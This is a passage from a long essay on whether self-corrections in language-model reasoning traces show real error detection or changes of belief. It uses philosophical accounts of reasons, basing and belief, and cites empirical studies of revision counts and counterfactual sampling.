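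A mechanism can recognise most reasons and still miss a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't see that yours is. His mechanism looks regular enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition, yet it seems unfair to blame him for failing to respond to a reason he could not recognise. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to fix this by also requiring that the mechanism be able to recognise the actual reason.

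Similarly, a model might catch almost every wrong product but miss this particular 58, then correct it through a routine retry. Experimenters might wrongly conclude from its high average that it had noticed the error. They can check by running the model many times from the exact line that contains the 58.

### Seventy revisions in a hundred

Suppose two models each revise their answer in 70 of 100 traces that contain an error. In 100 traces without errors, Model A revises in 65 and Model B in 8. Anyone who studied only the traces with errors would think the two were equally good at noticing mistakes.

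| | Revises after an error | Revises with no error | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.62 |

With samples of this size, a rough 95% interval for Model A's difference runs from −0.08 to 0.18, so the true difference could be zero. Model B's interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.72.

Even Model B's revisions are not good evidence of errors when errors are rare. If only 100 of its 1,000 traces contain an error, it will revise in about 70 of those and about 72 of the other 900. Slightly more than half of its revisions will be in traces without an error.

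The next step is to count how many of the 70 revisions repair the faulty step. If each trace has five steps and exactly one contains the error, a model that picked a step at random would pick the faulty one in 14 of its 70 revisions on average. If Model B picked it in 63, its revisions would depend heavily on where the error was. If it did so in only 14, it would apparently be detecting that there was an error without locating it.

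A high T doesn't show that a model detected an error before it wrote "Wait". The model that retries three results in ten at random has no error detection, yet it changes at least 27 of its 100 wrong answers and only 27 of its 900 right ones, so its T is at least 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.24. This happens because its fresh attempts are usually right, so they usually differ from a wrong answer and agree with a right one.

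To test whether the trigger itself responds to reasons, an experimenter has to make the same comparison for the cue word. This model writes "Wait" after 30% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, so the difference is zero. It would also be zero for the bookkeeper's Friday checks.

### When the correction would have come anyway

All these measures rely on *counterfactual dependence*, meaning that the effect would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the cause. Causation doesn't require such dependence. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees her fire and holds back. Her shot caused the death, even though the other assassin would have killed him if she hadn't fired.

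A revision could have a backup of this kind. The model's computation might detect that 58 isn't 17 × 4 and correct it. If it had missed the error, a check at the end of the trace might have produced the same correction. Removing the first detection would then leave the final answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the detection had done nothing. In *overdetermination*, a related case, two causes both operate and each would have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that interpreting neural networks by changing one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes.

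There is evidence that when one part of a language model is disabled, other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that, during factual recall, disabling one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, increased the effect of another layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation across several model families and sizes when they disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

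*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains some of this compensation differently. It argues that components already counteract each other in the intact model, so removing one shifts an existing balance. If so, a model that recovers from damage may not have had a spare error detector. None of these studies was about revisions, but they show why an experimenter who switches off a suspected detector and sees no change should not conclude that it was inactive.

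Lewis dealt with the assassins by following the chain of events. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's having taken aim. Once the bullet is in flight, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet. Researchers can do something similar with a trace, asking whether "Wait" depended on the slip, whether the repaired product depended on "Wait", and whether the final answer depended on the repaired product. But *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also points out that dependence may hold at every link without holding from the first event to the last, which makes it hard to interpret the relation between parts of a network that aren't directly connected.

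### When an error only disturbs the process

Dependence isn't sufficient either. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. The climber's desire caused the man to fall, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In an example from Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, Diana drafts a scathing email that she doesn't mean to send. She thinks how good sending it would feel, and her finger trembles with excitement and clicks the button.

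An error could produce a revision in the same deviant way. A wrong number makes a line of text unusual, and unusual text of any kind might make "Wait" more likely. The model would then start again and get the right answer. The revision would depend on the slip, since an ordinary line would not have prompted it, but a misprint could have had the same effect. A better comparison for 340 + 58 = 398 would therefore be a correct line that is equally surprising to the model, perhaps with one number spelled out in words. If the model revised just as often after that line, the mistake itself would not explain the revisions.

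A fresh attempt can still reach an answer through good reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model found the mistake in its earlier one.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks deviant cases trouble us because the person lacks control. He favours Frankfurt's idea of *guidance*, which depends on being ready to adjust if something goes off course. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is guiding it if she could step in effectively. This suggests disturbing a correction while it is under way. An experimenter could let the model write "Wait, 17 × 4 is" and then insert 78. A process that was guiding the correction should return to 68, while a lucky restart might well continue with the new mistake.

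Blake-Turner describes another response, which appeals to dispositions. A fragile vase normally breaks because it is fragile, but if a demon zaps it with a ray as it hits the floor, the break doesn't manifest its fragility. On this approach, people act on a reason when the action manifests a disposition to treat it as a reason. For example, they would cite it if asked, and would normally stop if they learned that it didn't support what they were doing. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a similar account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose that reason.

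Language models are so good at citing reasons that a cited reason is weak evidence that a revision responds to it. It is more informative to change the problem so that the reason no longer applies. Suppose a question asks for the total cost of 17 tickets at £20 and 17 programmes at £4, with £10 off the programme total. The programmes now cost £58, so the correct answer is £340 + £58 = £398. A model that responds to reasons should leave the 58 alone, or return to 398 if it had overlooked the discount. One that changes 58 to 68 whenever 17 and 4 appear nearby will make a correct answer wrong.

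Blake-Turner doubts that dispositions solve the philosophical problem, because we may need to know which causal chains are deviant before we can say whether an action manifests a disposition or merely fits one. An experiment can still rule out particular kinds of deviance, such as general surprise, without a definition that covers all of them.

### What the new answer is based on

Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case from Keith Lehrer that closely resembles the case of a model already settled on 408. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the tarot cards say so. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and he sees that it does. But the murders are so horrible that, without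 his faith in the cards, his wish to believe the killer had been found would have kept the argument from convincing him.

Lehrer thinks the argument can give the lawyer knowledge, although the cards sustain his belief. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the cards alone fix the lawyer's belief. If a model's internal computation had already fixed the answer as 408 before the model wrote the correct explanation that 17 × 4 is 68, the explanation would play the same role as the lawyer's argument. On Goldman's view, being correct would not make the explanation the basis of the answer.

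On some theories, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one. The encyclopedia describes an objection in which a cult leader tells Ezekiel that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but accepting it doesn't make his other beliefs rest on his belief in God. The same objection applies to a model that has learned to add a justification after every change. It may give 68 as the reason for 408 whether or not it was.

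The apparent direction of support can also be misleading. In Joseph Tolliver's example, a student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She could have calculated the length from the period, but her belief about the length doesn't rest on her belief about the period. A model can likewise get from 68 to 408 by adding 340, or from 408 to 68 by subtracting 340. To tell which it did, an experimenter could change the first product from 340 to 350. A model working backwards from 408 would then need 58 to reach that total, while one that multiplied 17 by 4 would still write 68.

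Kevin McCain's theory suggests testing separately whether a reason was needed and whether it was enough. He requires that a person's reasons directly cause the belief, and that they be sufficient to produce it when every other direct cause is removed. The multiplication example makes a similar test easy because there are at least two good reasons to reject 398. It is the wrong product, and it isn't divisible by 3, as any multiple of 24 must be.

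- If the slip is 59, the total becomes 399, which is divisible by 3. The wrong product is still there but the divisibility check passes. A model that corrects the line anyway didn't need the failed check.
- If the line reads 340 + 68 = 398, both products are right. A model that still rejects the total didn't need a wrong product to do so, because the failed check or the bad addition was enough.

If a model changed its answer after finding errors in two lines, and either error would have been enough to prompt the change, removing only one would make no difference. A researcher who tested only by removal might then conclude that neither error mattered. Testing whether each was sufficient would correct this. But sufficiency tests don't rule out deviant causal chains, where an error causes the revision without serving as a reason for it, because an error that merely disturbed the model might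 also be enough to make it start again.

McCain counts only direct causes in order to exclude deviant chains, but this also excludes some good reasoning. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, then on McCain's account her second conclusion depends on the original evidence but isn't based on it. Similarly, if the repaired product came between the slip and a final answer of 408, the answer would depend on the slip but not be based on it.

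Kieran Setiya thinks that acting for a reason requires causation but believing for a reason does not. On his view, believing something for a reason is just believing it and believing that the reason supports it. The four tests might then show why a model wrote 408 without showing what any belief of the model's was based on. Blake-Turner thinks belief and action are more alike, because people usually have several good reasons for a belief, just as they do for an action, and causation helps to identify which one it was based on.

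### Which process to hold fixed

The tests all require the same mechanism to operate before and after the reasons change, and it isn't obvious what that mechanism is. Fischer gives no definition and relies on intuitions about clear cases. Ordinary reasoning and secret brain stimulation are plainly different mechanisms, but few people have reliable intuitions about when two computations in a neural network are the same.

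The smallest candidate for the mechanism is a single forward pass, the computation that gives probabilities for one token. It is the right size for a claim about noticing, since the computation just before "Wait" might already represent that the product is wrong, but it is too small for a whole revision, which extends over many tokens. The whole trace is too large. If the mechanism included every word, changing 58 to 68 would create a different mechanism, so no test could hold the mechanism fixed.

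The most practical choice is the model and its sampler, continuing from a given point in the text with the same weights and settings, because an experimenter can hold these constant while changing the error. But this choice may group processes that Fischer would want to separate. Suppose a model revises out of habit in 20 of every 100 traces, whether or not they contain an error, and in another 50 of every 100 traces with errors because it detects the error. Its trigger sensitivity would be 0.50, which correctly reflects the detections, but a researcher could not use that score to tell which of the 70 revisions after errors were detections and which were habit.

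The experiment may also change the mechanism it is testing. When someone edits an error into a trace, the model has to continue from a mistake it might never have made itself. Switching off part of the network is closer to the interference in Frankfurt's cases, and the remaining process may no longer be the one that produced the original revision.

Sampling raises a further choice, because an experimenter can also hold the randomness fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this by writing the sampler as a rule in which chance is a separate input:

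next token = the token v with the largest ℓᵥ + gᵥ

Here ℓᵥ is the score the model gives to token v, and gᵥ is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution. If an experimenter changes the text but reuses the same random numbers, a different token can only result from a change in the scores. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this method to generate versions of a student's writing that would earn a different mark but otherwise stay close to the original.

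*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes replaying a run's random numbers with changed text from changing the text and sampling again. Suppose "Wait" has a 40% chance after the mistaken 398 and a 10% chance after the correct 408, and the model has only one other option. Fresh sampling shows that the slip raises the chance of "Wait" by 30 percentage points. If we replay only the runs in which the model wrote "Wait" after 398, with the same random numbers but the correct line, "Wait" will appear again in a quarter of them. In the other three-quarters, that particular "Wait" would not have appeared without the slip.

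The replay favours the word that the model wrote the first time. In this example, it gives "Wait" a 25% chance after the correct line, up from its ordinary 10%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-by-token replay always has this bias. Replay also becomes harder to interpret once the two texts diverge, because the same random numbers then apply to unrelated words. It is better suited to questions about one cue word, while fresh sampling is better for estimating the sensitivities of a whole revision.

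On Fischer's view, randomness doesn't rule out responsiveness to reasons. He doesn't want people's status as agents to depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature hold with a probability of 99% or 100%. A sampled revision can respond to reasons if the reasons affect how likely it is in the right way.

### Agents or mechanisms

Fischer and Ravizza assign responsiveness to mechanisms because of cases like Frankfurt's, in which a person could not have chosen differently because someone was standing by to interfere. The person's ordinary reasoning would still have responded to a good reason if left alone. Other philosophers object that only the person, not a mechanism inside them, recognises reasons. Frankfurt distinguished movements that a person guides from purposive movements guided by a mechanism that can't be identified with the person.

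*Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012) holds that something can be a mechanism and also respond to reasons. It claims that the roughly 6.6 billion people on Earth are such mechanisms to the extent that they are agents.

The four tests can show that a language model's process corrects errors selectively, whichever side is right. If only agents can respond to reasons, good results would still not settle whether an agent was responding to them. Sekatskaya would see little left to settle, because on her functionalist view an internal state is a belief if it plays the same causal role as a human belief. Someone who thinks that a model only reproduces patterns could accept every measurement and still deny that anything had changed its mind, because on that view nothing had believed the answer was 398.

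## Whether an intermediate answer is a belief

A change of mind requires an earlier view. A model that replaces 398 with 408 as its answer to 17 × 24 has changed its mind only if it first believed that the answer was 398, or held some similar attitude toward that answer. But the 398 might have been a guess, an assumption the model was testing, or a string of digits that expressed no view. The trace would look the same in each case.

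Many arguments about belief in language models get stuck on whether a machine can have real beliefs. David Chalmers has proposed talking about "quasi-beliefs" to set that question aside. This doesn't settle whether the intermediate answer 398 is a belief, because a model could have many quasi-beliefs about arithmetic without 398 being one of them.

### What the model would do with 398

On dispositional theories, believing something means being disposed to act on it, draw conclusions from it and say it when asked. An experimenter could test for these dispositions by stopping the trace right after 340 + 58 = 398 and asking whether 17 × 24 is more than 400, or how much change someone gets from £500 after buying 17 tickets at £24 each. A model that believes the product is 398 should answer "no" and "£102". If it answers "yes" and "£92", it wrote 398 without being disposed to rely on it.

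The best argument for this approach is that we judge people the same way, without looking inside their heads. But a language model tends to build on whatever is in its input. It might also answer "£102" if the experimenter had typed the 398, as a clerk can carry forward a figure from someone else's sheet without having an opinion about it. If the experimenter asks for 17 × 24 in a new conversation, the model will probably say 408. So any disposition to rely on 398 may last only as long as the number is in the text.

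Some philosophers also connect belief with a readiness to revise. In *Accounting for doxastic agency*, Keeling (2023) argues that people have agency over their beliefs partly because they are disposed to reassess them. If Sally believes it will rain and someone gives her evidence against this, she can't reply that she formed the belief a while ago and is stuck with it. Keeling means the kind of agency that makes people responsible for their beliefs, which she thinks also requires self-awareness. She allows that infants and penguins might have a more minimal kind.

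If beliefs are normally open to revision in this way, giving up 398 because the products don't add up is some evidence that the model believed that answer. A number that the model would repeat regardless of what the working showed would look more like mere output. Trigger sensitivity and content sensitivity would then be relevant both to whether the model had a belief to revise and to whether the revision responded to an error.

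Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, point out that people can reliably read a model's text as a reasoning trace only if the model's underlying beliefs change consistently as the text grows. Testing this on ordinary problems confuses consistency with ability, since a model may switch from 398 to 408 because it has got better at the problem by that point. They therefore use multiple-choice questions where any option counts as correct, and compare the model's beliefs before and after the text gets longer.

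### Belief-like states inside the model

Representational theories locate belief in an internal state that stands for something being the case and guides what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), propose four conditions for such states in language models. Roughly, they are:

- *accuracy*, meaning that the model's representations of what is true tend to be right;
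- *coherence*, so that a model that represents 17 × 24 = 408 as true represents 17 × 24 = 398 as false;
- *uniformity*, so that the model represents truth in the same way in arithmetic as in geography;
- *use*, meaning that the model relies on the representation when it produces text.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on any one condition. Researchers often look for these states with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. A probe may find an accurate signal that the model never uses.

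This approach can distinguish what a model writes from what it holds to be true. The model's internal state might represent 17 × 24 = 398 as false even while the model writes it. The 398 would then be a slip, and the correction would make the text match what the model had held to be true all along.

But the conditions suit lasting knowledge better than a number that matters for only one line. An experimenter cannot check accuracy on a single wrong answer, so they would have to identify the model's signal for truth from many other statements and then look for it at 398. It is also true that the line above ends in 398, and the model must keep track of that whatever it represents about the product. A probe that confused the two would mistake this record of the text for a belief about the product.

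### The most sensible interpretation

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, think that a system believes whatever we should attribute to it to make sense of its behaviour as that of a rational agent. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that rationality is needed because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. Attributing beliefs is therefore useful only if there is a standard for how beliefs and actions should fit together, though people don't fully meet such standards either.

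Suppose our model, asked for 17 × 4 on its own, answers 68 in 99 runs out of 100. The most sensible interpretation is that it believes 17 × 4 is 68 and wrote 58 by mistake. In early January, people often write last year's date without believing it is still last year. When they cross it out, they correct a slip, but they don't change their mind about what year it is.

Now suppose that the model treats 7 × 4 as 18 in problem after problem. It would also get 17 × 4 = 58, but in this case it makes sense to say that the model believes that answer, and correcting it would be a change of belief. The same revision can therefore be a change of mind in one model and not in another, and the trace would not show which it was.

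Many models may fall somewhere in between. If a model answers 68 in 60 of 100 runs and 58 in the other 40, neither belief explains its answers well. An interpretationist can accept this and say that the model has no definite belief about 17 × 4, just as a child who is still learning the multiplication table might have none.

### Text without a belief behind it

Murray Shanahan has suggested thinking of dialogue systems as playing a role. One of his examples is the game of twenty questions. A person playing fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one, and if someone reruns its last reply, it may name a different object that fits all the answers it gave. In the same way, 398 might be something a person doing the sum could plausibly have written at that point, and not an answer the model believed.

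Role play doesn't explain how the model gets its numbers right, though. An actor playing an accountant can say any plausible-sounding figure, but has to work out the sum if the audience is going to check it. Outcome rewards depend only on the final answer, so this reply is stronger for a final 408 than for an intermediate 398.

Kambhampati is sceptical of the trace itself. If its tokens help a model only by making a correct continuation easier to retrieve, the intermediate answer 398 could affect what comes next without meaning anything to the model. The training gives this view some support, since it rewards correct final answers whether or not the working means what it appears to mean.

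An experimenter could partly test this by changing the 398 in the ticket problem to 389. If the model's answer for the change due then went from £102 to £111, the model would be using the written figure as a number. But a pocket calculator also does this, so doing it isn't enough for belief. Even if Kambhampati is right about the written tokens, the model might have beliefs about the product that it doesn't write down.

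### Suppositions and working assumptions

The usual proof that √2 is irrational starts by supposing that it equals a fraction in its lowest terms. This leads to a contradiction, so the mathematician rejects the supposition. They haven't changed their mind about √2, because they never thought it was a fraction.

*Supposing* something means treating it as true for the moment to see what follows. *Accepting* it, as philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief, means adopting it as a premise for some purpose. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent, and build her whole case on it, while privately doubting it. Her job gives her a reason to accept this, but she can't decide to believe it for that reason. If she drops the assumption when the trial ends, she hasn't changed her mind about whether her client is guilty.

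Reasoning traces contain many suppositions. A model looking for the square root of 225 might write "try 14", get 196, and then try 15. This counts as a revision because it replaced one candidate answer with another, but it was only testing whether 14 would work. Words such as "suppose" and "try" make some suppositions easy to spot, but others are harder. When R1 fixed Pierre's seat at the round table and got 240, it may have been trying out a method without giving up its earlier answer of 720.

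Asking questions outside the immediate purpose can help tell a supposition from a belief. The lawyer might give a spouse at home a different answer from the one the jury heard. A model that was only trying 14 should calculate 14 × 14 correctly but say "no" if someone interrupts to ask whether it thinks 14 is the answer. The 398 doesn't look much like a supposition, because the model presents it as the result of an addition and gives no sign of trying it out. If the number was more than text, it was more likely a belief or a slip.

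### "The answer is 42. Wait, let me verify"

In many traces, the model states an answer and immediately starts to check it. It writes "The answer is 42," which sounds like a settled belief, and then "let me verify," as if the question were still open. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an answer is compatible with treating the question as open.

Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and believes it is off. On the way out, they wonder whether it is off, look at the dial, and conclude again that it is. Friedman argues that genuine inquiry requires wanting to find something out, and that anyone who wonders about a question is suspending judgement on it. It would be odd, for example, to say that you know who won the 2016 election but are curious who won. On this view, the person checking the stove goes from belief to suspended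 judgement and back to belief.

On this account, if the model is really verifying its answer, it suspends judgement about 42 at "Wait", before it has found anything wrong with 42. If the check then gives 44, the model moves from suspended judgement to the new answer.

In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard (2022) argues that people can check something while they still believe it, and even while they know it. In one example, Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets x = 15, and later puts 15 back into the equation to become more confident. In another, Alysha and Brad both know the answers to many questions in a maths exam, but only Alysha has studied enough to have time to check hers. It would be strange if checking made her lose her knowledge while Brad kept his because he ran out of time.

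Woodard holds that inquiry requires being open to the possibility of error, which is compatible with belief. On this view, the model could keep believing that the answer is 42 until its check revealed a problem, and switching to 44 would be an ordinary change of belief.

An experimenter probably couldn't settle this by asking the model questions right after "Wait" to see if it still relies on 42. As Woodard explains, Friedman thinks it is possible but irrational to believe something while suspending judgement about it. So if the model still relied on 42, Friedman could say that it was irrational, or that it wasn't really inquiring.

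Some positions fall in between. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, thinks it can be reasonable to set aside something one knows for a particular inquiry. Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, agrees with Woodard that checking what one knows can be rational, but describes it as making sure that one knows. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* is closer to Friedman. In its example, Andrea has worked out that a bill comes to $45 but has evidence that her thinking may be unreliable. The paper holds that she ought to double-check, and that this duty conflicts with keeping her belief. A model that often makes slips might be in a similar position, if its past errors count as part of its evidence.

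Despite their disagreement, Friedman and Woodard both hold that people can double-check only what they already think. If you have no idea where your passport is, looking in your bag is a check but not a double-check. The words "let me verify" could introduce either, so they don't show that the model believed 42. It may have written the number as a hypothesis, which Woodard mentions as one of several attitudes between belief and disbelief, and may be settling the question for the first time.

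Both also exclude checks that only look like inquiry. Friedman mentions people who jiggle a lock a few extra times, more as a tic than to find anything out. In Woodard's example of *ersatz* double-checking, Eliza is certain that she has bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend. A model that writes "let me verify" because training rewarded text containing that phrase may be doing something similar. Even so, such a check can find a mistake, as the bookkeeper's Friday routine did.

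Friedman's main argument is that people who keep checking and getting the same answer eventually have evidence too good to justify suspending judgement. They should then stop, even if another check would improve their evidence slightly. R1's repeated checks of the 3 bolts of fiber resemble this case, but the criticism applies only if R1 kept reopening the question. If R1 never doubted the 3, it wasted words but didn't commit the fault Friedman describes.

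### Whether stating an answer expresses a belief

If sincere statements always expressed beliefs, there would be a shorter argument that the model believed 17 × 24 is 398. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* quotes Timothy Williamson's suggestion that we can regard assertion as "the verbal counterpart of judgement" and judgement as occurrent belief, meaning belief that is active in the mind at that moment.

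The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without our knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that one believes it. One can still sensibly suppose it for the sake of argument.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise Moore's paradox. They used eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged statements by an imaginary speaker, Robin, on 200 matters, such as whether a side gate is closed. Robin followed "The side gate is closed" with "but I don't believe that", with the harmless "but that's okay", or with the contradictory "but it isn't".

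Like people, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often. Rewording the Moorean sentences mostly made no difference. In another version, a teacher asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. This raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 for the harmless sentence. The models therefore distinguished between asserting something and reading it aloud.

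Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements came from thinking about what Robin believed. They described twelve situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked how likely it was that she was in each situation when she said it. For someone who reasons about the speaker, the two sets of answers are connected:

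P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing the sentence should rule that situation out. The models often failed to make this inference. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. The Gemma models, Haiku and all but the smallest Qwen model expected her to say that the gate was not closed, and ruled out her saying the Moorean sentence. But when they were given the Moorean sentence, they treated this situation as a possible explanation.

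Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Models accepted 2% to 34% of the situations that their own answers should have ruled out, depending on the model family, and this rose to 27% to 58% with reasoning. In the traces, Zheng and colleagues found that models usually rejected the Moorean sentence by citing a rule about assertion or the paradox itself. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers, though they caution that traces may not reflect the underlying computation.

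All of this concerns judgements about Robin, so it doesn't show whether a model believes its own assertions. It does weaken the argument that a model must be vouching for 398 because it understands what assertion involves. A model could know the rule and still not follow it. A more direct test would stop a model after it stated an answer and ask whether it believed that answer. If its statements were tied to its beliefs, it should rarely say "no" unless it had found a problem.

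It also isn't clear that writing 398 in a trace is an assertion. People don't assert everything they jot down in rough working. Zheng and colleagues note that someone acting a part, like someone reading aloud, doesn't present the content as their own claim. If Shanahan is right about role play, the paradox only concerns what the character ought to believe, not the model.

### Whose belief it would be

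The model, meaning the trained network, is the obvious candidate for the believer, but lasting knowledge, such as that 17 × 4 is 68, is easier to attribute to it than an answer that appears in a single trace. The same network may be handling thousands of conversations at once. It could be writing 398 in one and 408 in another, and it would be strange to conclude that it believes both.

Another candidate for who changes their mind is the speaker the model simulates. In the trace, this speaker thinks the answer is 398, notices a mistake and concludes that it is 408. The speaker changes their mind in the same sense as a character in a novel does. Because the text makes this true, no experiment could show otherwise, and we can learn nothing from it about what caused the revision.

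The believer might also be the model together with its written trace. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar proposal about people. They imagined Otto, who has memory loss and keeps a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. He uses the notebook as other people use their memory, so they argue that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. A trace serves some of the same functions for a model. This would also explain why a disposition to rely on 398 could disappear in a new conversation, which would not include the trace.

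One weakness of the comparison is that Otto trusts his notebook without question, while a model may write "Wait" directly after its own result. Pamela Hieronymi's view of belief raises another problem. Keeling reports that she denies that her beliefs sit in her mind like last week's lecture on a hard drive, and calls them her "present, ongoing take on what is so". The written 398 is much more like the lecture. It stays in the text after the correction, when the model no longer relies on it, so the number itself can't be the belief. At most, the belief was the way the model, together with its text, relied on that number for a few lines.

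### Boyle's objection to discrete judgements

Hieronymi's remark belongs to a wider dispute about what happens when people make up their minds. Boyle (2011), in *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, criticises what he calls the Process Theory, which holds that people determine their own beliefs only when they consciously deliberate about a question and reach a judgement that changes what they believe. He thinks this account of judging and its relation to belief is unacceptable. In his view, a rational creature's beliefs are themselves "acts of reason", which express its capacity to make up its mind for as long as it holds them.

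Hieronymi makes a similar point about revision in a passage that *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* quotes. She says that her beliefs change as she thinks about what is true, and that she doesn't typically notice that a belief no longer matches what she thinks and then act to change it.

On Boyle's view, believing that the answer is 408 would have to include what happens after the model writes it, such as using 408 in later steps and being ready to give it up for a good reason. It would therefore be a mistake to look for the change of mind at the "Wait" or where the model writes 408. A trace still makes revision look as it does in the Process Theory, since the model states an answer, stops, deliberates and states another.

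Keeling mentions critics who deny that a belief can be active in itself, and she prefers to explain agency through dispositions to reason. But she accepts part of the objection, that how Sally first came to believe it would rain doesn't explain why she still believes it. A defender of the Process Theory can also point out that some changes of mind happen at a particular moment. The bookkeeper could say exactly when she stopped believing her old total.

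The disagreement affects how to describe R1's shifting answers to the round-table problem. If each stated answer was a judgement that produced a belief, R1 changed its mind repeatedly. If belief requires a view that the model continues to hold for reasons, R1 may have believed none of these numbers and been undecided the whole time.

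## What counts of revisions in reasoning traces show

Researchers can count revisions without deciding whether a model believes its intermediate answers. They need many traces, a rule for what counts as a revision, and a way to grade the final answers. In the largest count, by D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, traces with revisions were much less likely to end in a correct answer than traces without them. If revisions were mostly successful repairs, we might expect traces that contain them to do well.

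### A million traces from small models

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained small models with reinforcement learning and saved copies, or *checkpoints*, along the way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics only. Each checkpoint attempted every test question eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), which produced more than a million traces in total.

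To count as a shift, a passage needed both a cue, such as "wait" or "on second thought", and a material change, such as rejecting a hypothesis or switching method. Software searched for the cue, and GPT-4o judged whether a real change followed. Doubtful cases counted as no shift, and GPT-4o's instructions included the line "Be conservative; these events are rare", so the count is probably too low. Volunteers also labelled 20 traces, and GPT-4o's labels matched the majority's on 90% of them. Pairs of volunteers agreed only about 70% of the time, which suggests that the category itself has unclear boundaries.

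The overall shift rate was 6.31% for all models and tasks combined. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one.

| Task (1.5B model) | Traces | With a shift | Right, no shift | Right, with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
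| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 16.44% | 2.57% |

The bottom row is misleading because about 83% of this model's shifts were in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether it shifted or not. Even if shifts had made no difference within any task, shifted traces would have been right only about 5.2% of the time. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points between 16.44% and 2.57%.

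The mathematics row is better evidence, and the difference there is still large. The larger models were also right less often in maths traces with a shift. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen was right in 66.1% of traces without a shift and 28.2% of those with one. For Llama, the figures were 45.7% and 28.2%. In crosswords, traces with a shift did better than the others, but once D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allowed for differences between clues, the advantage shrank to about 3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

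Training didn't make shifts more frequent or more useful. This is some evidence against the original "aha moment" account, in which the reward gradually trains a model to rethink.

### A strict definition of an aha moment

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined a formal "aha moment", which belongs to a problem at a particular checkpoint. It has three conditions:

- at every earlier checkpoint, the model nearly always failed the problem;
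- at every earlier checkpoint, it rarely shifted while working on it;
- at this checkpoint, its attempts with a shift are right more often than its attempts overall, by some margin.

With eight attempts and the paper's usual threshold of one in eight, the first two conditions require that no earlier attempt was right and that none contained a shift. Only 1.79% of samples met the full definition.

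This definition is a reasonable test of the popular idea that a model suddenly acquires an insight during training, but it doesn't test reconsideration. A model that regularly caught its slips on problems it could sometimes solve would never meet the definition, because it would already have had some successes. The third condition can also depend on a single attempt. In one of the printed maths examples, only one of eight attempts contained a shift, and it was the only one marked right. The problem asks for a sum of absolute values of integers, which is 27, but the answer printed for that attempt is −1/27.

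### Does a shift mean the model was unstable?

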